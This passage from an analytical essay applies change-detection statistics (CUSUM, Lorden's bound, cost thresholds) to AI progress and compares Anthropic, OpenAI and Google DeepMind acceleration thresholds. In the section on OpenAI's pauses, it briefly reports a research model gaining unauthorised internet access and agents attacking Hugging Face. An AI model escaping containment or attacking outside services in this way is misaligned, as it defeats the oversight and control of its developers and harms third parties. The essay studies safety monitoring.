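People therefore overreacted to single releases and underreacted to the trend. This fits Massey and Wu's account, since one disappointing model is a vivid but noisy signal, while the slope through 17 record-setting models is less striking but much more informative. However, it is easy to call a signal noisy after learning that it misled people, so a fair test would have someone rate the signals before the outcomes are known.

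*AI 2027* erred in both directions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that quantitative progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which later data raised to about 75%. By November, however, Lifland and colleagues put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the scenario. A forecaster who asked only whether progress overall was ahead of or behind the scenario would have missed this difference.

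### Whether a large update reveals an earlier mistake

Mowshowitz argues that anyone who made a major update on the METR report was probably right to do so but had made an earlier mistake. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing rapid internal progress for months, and six weeks earlier the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. He made only minor updates himself.

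A large update can be correct, though. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that progress has doubled, and expects METR to report a doubling 80% of the time if it has and 10% of the time if it hasn't. The forecaster should then move to 67% if METR reports a doubling and to 5% if it doesn't. Weighted by the probability of each report, these average 20%, so the forecaster had no reason to change the estimate beforehand. If the forecaster made a mistake, it was starting at 20% when public evidence justified more.

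Mowshowitz's case is strongest on the pace of progress. Anthropic's published ratio had already reached about 1.7, and the unreleased models in METR's data raised it only to 1.9. Someone who had studied the published ratio had little reason to update much on pace alone.

The report mainly added information about the cause, since METR judged from redacted data that AI was behind most of the acceleration. Anthropic had said publicly that the speed-up from AI was still below a factor of 2, which was as consistent with 1.2 as with 1.9. A company also has reasons to talk up its progress or play down a risk, so an outside team's judgement deserved some extra weight. The private data justified updating on the cause, but METR's doubts about its own estimate limited how far.

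In *Quickly, There's No Time*, published nine days later, Mowshowitz (2026) repeated the criticism but worried that some people were now overreacting. He put the chance that the kind of AI researcher AI Futures describes would arrive in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

### Forecasts that others can check

Dated records are better evidence of how forecasters reacted than recollections, because anyone can say afterwards that the signs were obvious. The Redwood Research post is a good model because it states what evidence would change its author's forecast and by how much. If Anthropic's staff were working as if four times as fast, the author's median forecast for the wait until AI can replace software engineers would fall from four years to about 1.3. Under the post's formula, a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI implies that staff are working as if about 3.7 times as fast, which is close to the fourfold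 case. Readers can now check whether the author's forecast changed as the post said it would.

Such a commitment also has to specify how to convert an increase in labour into an increase in the pace of progress. Under Redwood Research's formula, labour must increase 5.3-fold to double the pace. The post puts the figure for AI Futures' model at around eight, and Anthropic's estimate was about forty. A measured sixfold increase in labour would therefore be enough to double the pace only under Redwood's formula.

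Forecasters who are unsure which regime they are in can publish a forecast for each and score both. Suppose the old trend predicts a gain of 8 points on a capability index over the next year and the new trend predicts 15, each with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 3 points. A gain of 14 would be about seven times as probable under the new trend, which would raise the probability of that trend from 50% to about 87%. A gain of 11.5 would favour neither trend, even though a single blended forecast of 11.5 would have scored best.

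A forecast needs a measure that will still be reliable when the forecast comes due. METR's old task suite is unreliable above 16 hours, so it can't be used to tell which of Cotra's forecasts, 24 hours or 100 hours, was closer. A forecaster can name a substitute measure in advance, such as the share of week-long projects on a fixed list that agents complete.

Publishing the previous forecast next to the new one makes drift visible. Sentinel, a group of forecasters who scan the news for signs of global catastrophe, did this in one issue of its newsletter. It gave a 52% chance of a US airstrike on Venezuelan soil by a set date, with individual forecasts ranging from 36% to 65%, and noted that the figure had been 61% the week before. Forecasters should also fix the scoring rule in advance, because the choice of method can change the result. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated progress at 58–66% of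 the *AI 2027* pace when they grouped predictions by category, but the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

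## Alarm rules and the thresholds AI companies have set

Forecasters can revise a probability every month, but someone eventually has to decide whether to stop a test, restrict a model or call in investigators. An alarm rule states in advance which data will trigger that decision. The rule can fail by raising a false alarm when nothing has changed, or by raising an alarm long after a real change. The time between the change and the alarm is the detection delay. Reducing false alarms usually lengthens the delay, so choosing a rule means deciding how much of each to accept.

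### Page's CUSUM

In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page published a rule for factories that wanted to notice quickly when a process started to produce more faulty goods. His cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a running score. For monthly incident counts it is

new score = max(0, old score + k × ln(s) − (s − 1) × m)

where k is the number of incidents this month, m is the number expected at the old rate, and s is the size of the rise to detect. The invented record averages six incidents a year, so m is 0.5. To detect a doubling, s is 2. Each incident then adds 0.69 to the score, each month subtracts 0.5, and the score never drops below zero. The alarm sounds when the score reaches a level chosen beforehand, such as 3.

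While the old rate holds, the score would lose an average of 0.15 a month without the floor at zero, so it stays low. After the rate doubles, the score gains an average of 0.193 a month. Dividing the alarm level of 3 by that gain gives a first-order estimate of the delay, about 15 months. A score rebuilt for a fivefold rise gains 1.61 per incident and loses 2 a month. After a rise of that size, it climbs by an average of 2.02 a month, and the estimated delay is about six weeks.

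The floor matters because a long quiet period would otherwise build up a large negative score. After five years at the old rate, a score without a floor would typically be −9, and if the rate then doubled, the score would take four years to return to zero.

The score is the logarithm of a Bayes factor, reset to zero whenever it falls below zero. With a threshold of 3, the alarm sounds when the data since some past date are about 20 (e³) times as probable under the higher rate as under the old one.

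The first-order estimate is too long for a doubling, mainly because the floor stops early bad luck from lowering the score. The table gives calculated averages for the invented record, with the score starting at zero.

| Rise the score is built for | Alarm level | Months to a false alarm | Delay for a doubling (months) | Delay for a fivefold rise (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 2 | 40 | 7 | 1.7 |
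| Doubling | 3 | 137 | 12 | 2.5 |
| Doubling | 4 | 414 | 17 | 3.3 |
| Fivefold | 3 | 23 | 6 | 1.3 |
| Fivefold | 4.6 | 138 | 15 | 2.1 |

Raising the level by one point makes false alarms about three times rarer and delays detection of a doubling by five months. The same level gives different false alarm rates for different scores. At level 3, the score built for a fivefold rise gives a false alarm every two years, since two incidents within three days are enough to trigger it. When levels are set so that false alarms are equally rare, using the score built for the wrong size of rise delays detection by only a few months for a doubling and a couple of weeks for a fivefold rise.

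Suppose incidents came every second month in the first year, with the last at the end of month 12, and three more came in month 13. The score designed to detect a doubling of the incident rate, updated daily as in the table, would end month 13 at 2.27. One incident in month 14 would bring the score to 2.46 by the end of that month, while two would take it past the alarm threshold of 3.

These figures assume that the old rate is exactly 0.5 a month, which one year of data can't establish. If the true rate had been 0.75 all along, the level-3 alarm for a doubling would sound after about 26 months on average, even with no change. Changes in exposure are easier to handle if someone measures them. If agent use triples, m triples, and the score falls by 1.5 a month instead of 0.5.

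### The best achievable delay

In 1971 the mathematician Gary Lorden proved a limit on how fast any alarm rule can be. Suppose that false alarms must be at least γ months apart on average. Lorden measured the delay in the worst case, with the change arriving at the least convenient moment after the most misleading data. For large γ, no rule can achieve an average worst-case delay much shorter than

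ln(γ) / I

where I is the average monthly gain in the log of the Bayes factor after the change. That is the same 0.19 for a doubling and 2.02 for a fivefold rise. CUSUM reaches this limit, and George Moustakides proved in 1986 that it is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure, even when γ is not large.

The formula describes how the delay grows as false alarms become rarer, but it predicts a particular detector's delay poorly when γ is small. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds about 12 months to the time needed to detect a doubling, but only five weeks for a fivefold rise. No analysis of the same counts can avoid this added delay. A forecaster who wants to detect a doubling sooner needs more informative data, such as near misses or logs of attempted break-ins.

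Lorden's result assumes that the observations are independent, that both rates are known, and that the change is sudden and permanent. AI incidents are often not independent. If one flaw produces three reports in a week, CUSUM adds 2.08 to the score when it should add 0.69, and the real false alarm rate is higher than the one in the table.

### When to act

The right alarm level depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the regime has changed, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and not acting has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is cheaper when

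p > F / (F + M)

If a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the forecaster should act at 10%.

Under this rule, people can disagree about the probability of a change and still make the same decision. After the three incidents in month 13, one method of updating gave a probability of 17% and another gave 47%. Someone whose threshold is 10% would act on either figure, while someone for whom the two mistakes are equally bad would wait for 50% and act on neither.

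The rule also assumes that the choice is now or never. In the early 1960s the Soviet mathematician Albert Shiryaev solved the problem for someone who can wait for more data. His version sets a fixed penalty for a false alarm and a further penalty for each month of delay after a real change. The best policy is to act as soon as the probability of a change passes a fixed level, chosen to allow for what one might learn from the next data.

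Suppose a false alarm causes a loss of 10, a missed fivefold rise causes a loss of 90 spread evenly over a year, and acting stops any further loss from the rise. If the probability of a rise is 15%, the average loss is 8.5 from acting immediately and 13.5 from never acting, so acting is better under the simple rule. Waiting one month, and then acting only if at least two incidents occur, reduces the average loss to 5.4. At 47%, acting immediately has an average loss of 5.3, while waiting a month has one of at least 8.8. Allowing a one-month wait therefore raises the probability needed to justify immediate action from 10% to about 30%.

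Waiting is valuable here because a one-month delay causes only a twelfth of the damage. If all the damage came in the first month, waiting would be as harmful as missing the change, and the threshold would go back to 10%.

### The companies' thresholds

AI companies have published thresholds at which they plan to strengthen their safety measures. Some of these thresholds concern the speed of AI progress, so they are alarm rules for a regime change.

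Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, sets a threshold for automated research that is met by either a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost or "dramatic acceleration". For the second, Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at double the earlier rate, AI's automation of research must plausibly explain a substantial part of it, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if the effective scale of training had been growing 9-fold a year, it would have to grow 81-fold.

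OpenAI's April 2025 framework sets the threshold at a generational improvement in "1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024", sustained for several months. Its example is an improvement like that from the model o1 to o3 in only four weeks. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework refers to a model whose use has led to "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collects these wordings and proposes a model that speeds up progress to at least five times the trend for at least three months as a minimum that all three companies could accept.

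| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anterola and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 2 times | 5 times | "Substantially" | 5 times |
| Baseline | Expected pace, and fastest extended pace, without much help from AI | 2024 | "Historical rates" | A fixed past trend |
| Measure | "Aggregate capabilities" | Time per model generation | None named | Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) |
| Duration | None stated for the faster pace | Several months | None stated | Three months |
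| Judge | Anthropic, with outside review of its risk reports | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anyone with the scores |
| Likely delay | About a year from data alone, possibly none from a forecast | Several months | Impossible to estimate | At least three months |

Whether progress crosses a threshold can depend on the baseline. Anthropic's February 2026 version referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Progress on the public ECI after April 2024 was already 1.85 times as fast as before, so measured against a baseline from before the speed-up, the whole industry would have been close to a doubling before AI was doing much research. The July version guards against that false alarm by also requiring double the fastest pace that Anthropic has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI.

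Other wording changes also affected when the alarm would trigger. Anthropic (2026) explained in its log of policy updates that readers could have read the February wording as doubling researchers' productivity, and in April it clarified that it meant doubling the pace of progress. The late-April version, as quoted by Anterola and colleagues, required only that the trend "could lead" to greater acceleration, but by July this had to seem likely. That change and the extra baseline make the alarm harder to trigger, so a verdict from November isn't directly comparable with one from April.

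### Twice as fast for a year, or five times for three months

Anterola and colleagues show that the Anthropic and OpenAI thresholds can represent the same amount of extra progress. Anthropic's threshold, a year at double speed, adds one extra year of normal progress, or (2 − 1) × 1. OpenAI's, several months at five times the normal speed, also adds one year if "several" means three, or (5 − 1) × 0.25. The comparison also assumes that both companies have the same baseline.

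Doubling the pace of progress for a year adds as much extra progress as a fivefold acceleration for three months, so the two changes are about equally easy to distinguish from noise when comparing only two scores. If the normal pace is 16.4 points a year and each model's score has an independent error of 3 points, both thresholds require a gain about 16 points above normal. Measurement error alone would produce that in roughly one comparison in 18,000. After only three months, a doubling would add only about 4 points, which error alone would produce about one time in six. Using more models shortens the wait, but the quick detection that Ho and colleagues achieved in simulations came with a false alarm in 38% of simulated histories.

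The proposed common rule compares a company's newest frontier model with an earlier one:

r = (new score − earlier score) / time between the two models

The company crosses the threshold if r is at least five times the baseline slope and the models are at least three months apart. Anterola and colleagues insist on a fixed baseline, because a steady acceleration might never cross the threshold if the baseline moved with recent progress.

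They tested the rule on Claude Mythos Preview, using scores read from Anthropic's chart. Its predecessor, Opus 4.6, was only two months older, so they compared Mythos with Opus 4.5. Mythos gained 16 points in 134 days, or 43.6 points a year. The baseline rate, from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was 16.4 points a year, so the ratio was 2.66. Using Opus 4.6 instead gave a ratio of 3.29, still below the threshold. Mythos would have had to score about 30 points above Opus 4.5 to cross it.

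The rule is simple enough for outsiders to check, but it would never trigger an alarm if a company doubled its pace and stayed there. It also can't distinguish a step from a slope change because it uses only two scores, so a single large jump would count as months of fast progress. Anterola and colleagues present the rule as a minimum, and companies could keep stricter thresholds of their own.

Anterola and colleagues also acknowledge that a company could delay a release to lower its measured pace, so they would prefer to use the date when a model became available internally. According to Brinsa, METR had such dates for Anthropic's unreleased models, but the public usually doesn't. Any rule that uses finished models also triggers an alarm late, because the research behind each model took place months earlier.

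Anterola and colleagues' formula doesn't test whether AI caused the acceleration. They argue that faster progress may justify stronger safety measures whatever its cause, since it leaves less time to prepare for misuse. That is a good reason to have an alarm for general preparedness that ignores the cause. Anthropic's requirement is more useful for predicting whether the acceleration will reinforce itself.

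### The dispute over Anthropic's threshold

Between August and November 2026, Anthropic, METR and Ajeya Cotra gave different answers to whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold.

| Date | Source | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic's risk report | AI was speeding up research, but by less than a factor of 2 |
| 2 November | Anthropic's amended prospectus | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
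| 5 November | METR | The July models had plausibly crossed it |
| 6 November | Cotra | Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model had not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Anthropic's second amendment | Anthropic had met it, judging by expected future progress |

The August report covered February to July. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) notes that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's production systems. The blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence because its best task-based tests had saturated. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has oversight powers at Anthropic, could have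 requested an outside review but had not when Mowshowitz wrote about the report.

METR reviewed the section on automated research anyway, as part of its wider assessment, and agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. Zinner (2026) adds in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the July models had not crossed the threshold. In its earlier review of the February report, METR had objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the chance that AI could greatly speed up research well before automating all of it.

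Cotra based her verdict on METR's public report and the wording of the policy. Her case is strong on the cause, because the policy requires only that AI plausibly has a substantial role, and METR thought AI was behind most of the current acceleration. Her case is weaker on the pace. A bell curve fitted to METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 on a logarithmic scale gives a 37% to 56% chance that the true figure is above 2, depending on where the curve is centred, so the data don't justify a confident yes or no.

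Anthropic's November determination avoids this problem by relying on expectations. Zinner quotes the company as saying it met the threshold through "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". This is consistent with the system card published the day before, which judged a single existing model. An alarm that uses forecasts can sound before the benchmark data are conclusive. Anthropic had reason to want one, since it had not identified a significant past acceleration until after it happened, as it admitted in the 2 November filing.

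Outsiders can't check the forecast. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and it redacted the forecasts that METR had seen. A company preparing to sell shares also has a legal incentive to disclose risks early, and it may benefit if investors believe its technology is improving quickly. The determination is good evidence that Anthropic took the acceleration seriously, but it adds little to METR's estimate of the pace.

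METR dates the faster pace to October 2025, so Anthropic's alarm came about 13 months later. Part of that delay was reasonable, because METR thought other causes had played a large role at first. Under the policy, Anthropic responds to crossing the threshold with plans for ambitious security research, complete logs of important AI development, systematic alignment assessments, stronger tests of its safeguards, and risk reports with outside review. The policy doesn't require a pause, though Anthropic says it can still pause whenever it thinks that appropriate.

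Under the cost rule, such a response should have a low trigger. A false alarm would waste little, because Anthropic had already launched the security projects by April and better logs would be useful even if progress had not sped up. An even chance of a doubling is far more than enough to justify these measures, but it might not justify one that cost Anthropic much more, such as stopping development while competitors continued.

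### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI twice paused some of its work in 2026 before anyone could know whether its incidents reflected a lasting change. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026) that the company announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning on 18 August. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

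An 11-day pause does little harm compared with the damage an uncontained model might do, so it can be justified even though one model getting online is very weak statistical evidence about a base rate. If a false alarm wastes 11 days of work and a miss would set the company back a year, the company should pause when the probability of a real problem reaches about 3%. Waiting for a second and third event would have improved the estimate of the rate, but each of those events might have been another break-in.

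A pause can also be useful if the models' tendencies haven't changed, which makes a false alarm less wasteful. OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Closing a route to the internet reduces future incidents whether models have become more reckless or were always likely to use such a route.

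OpenAI had made the opposite choice after its 27 June alert and let the test continue. Agents attacked Hugging Face 11 days later. That outcome alone doesn't prove the decision was wrong, because OpenAI may have had many similar alerts that led to nothing. Judging its alarm rule would require knowing how many alerts there were, how many of them staff dismissed and what followed each one.

### Alarms that people stop believing

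People commonly object to low thresholds because too many false alarms make people stop listening. The cost rule makes this a serious problem, since someone who acts whenever an accurate probability reaches exactly 10% will find nothing wrong nine times out of ten. CUSUM has the same problem when real changes are rare. With the level-3 score for a doubling and one real change every 20 years, only about one alarm in three would be genuine.

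The harm counted for a false alarm should include lost credibility. If a false alarm does 10 units of harm directly and another 10 because people will respond more slowly next time, and a miss does 90, the threshold rises from 10% to 18%. This justifies a higher threshold, but not waiting for conclusive evidence. Late alarms damage credibility too. In November, readers learned that Anthropic's private August estimate had been just below 2, which gave them reason to trust its next public "not yet" less.

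Several alarm levels would reduce the problem. In the invented record, a score of 2 could prompt somebody to read the logs and check whether the incidents share a cause, which would happen needlessly about once every three years. A score of 4 could trigger a pause, with a false alarm about once every 35 years. Anthropic similarly says in its policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding responses. A company could also publish how often it expects a false alarm at each level, so that false alarms at about that rate would not count as failures of the rule.
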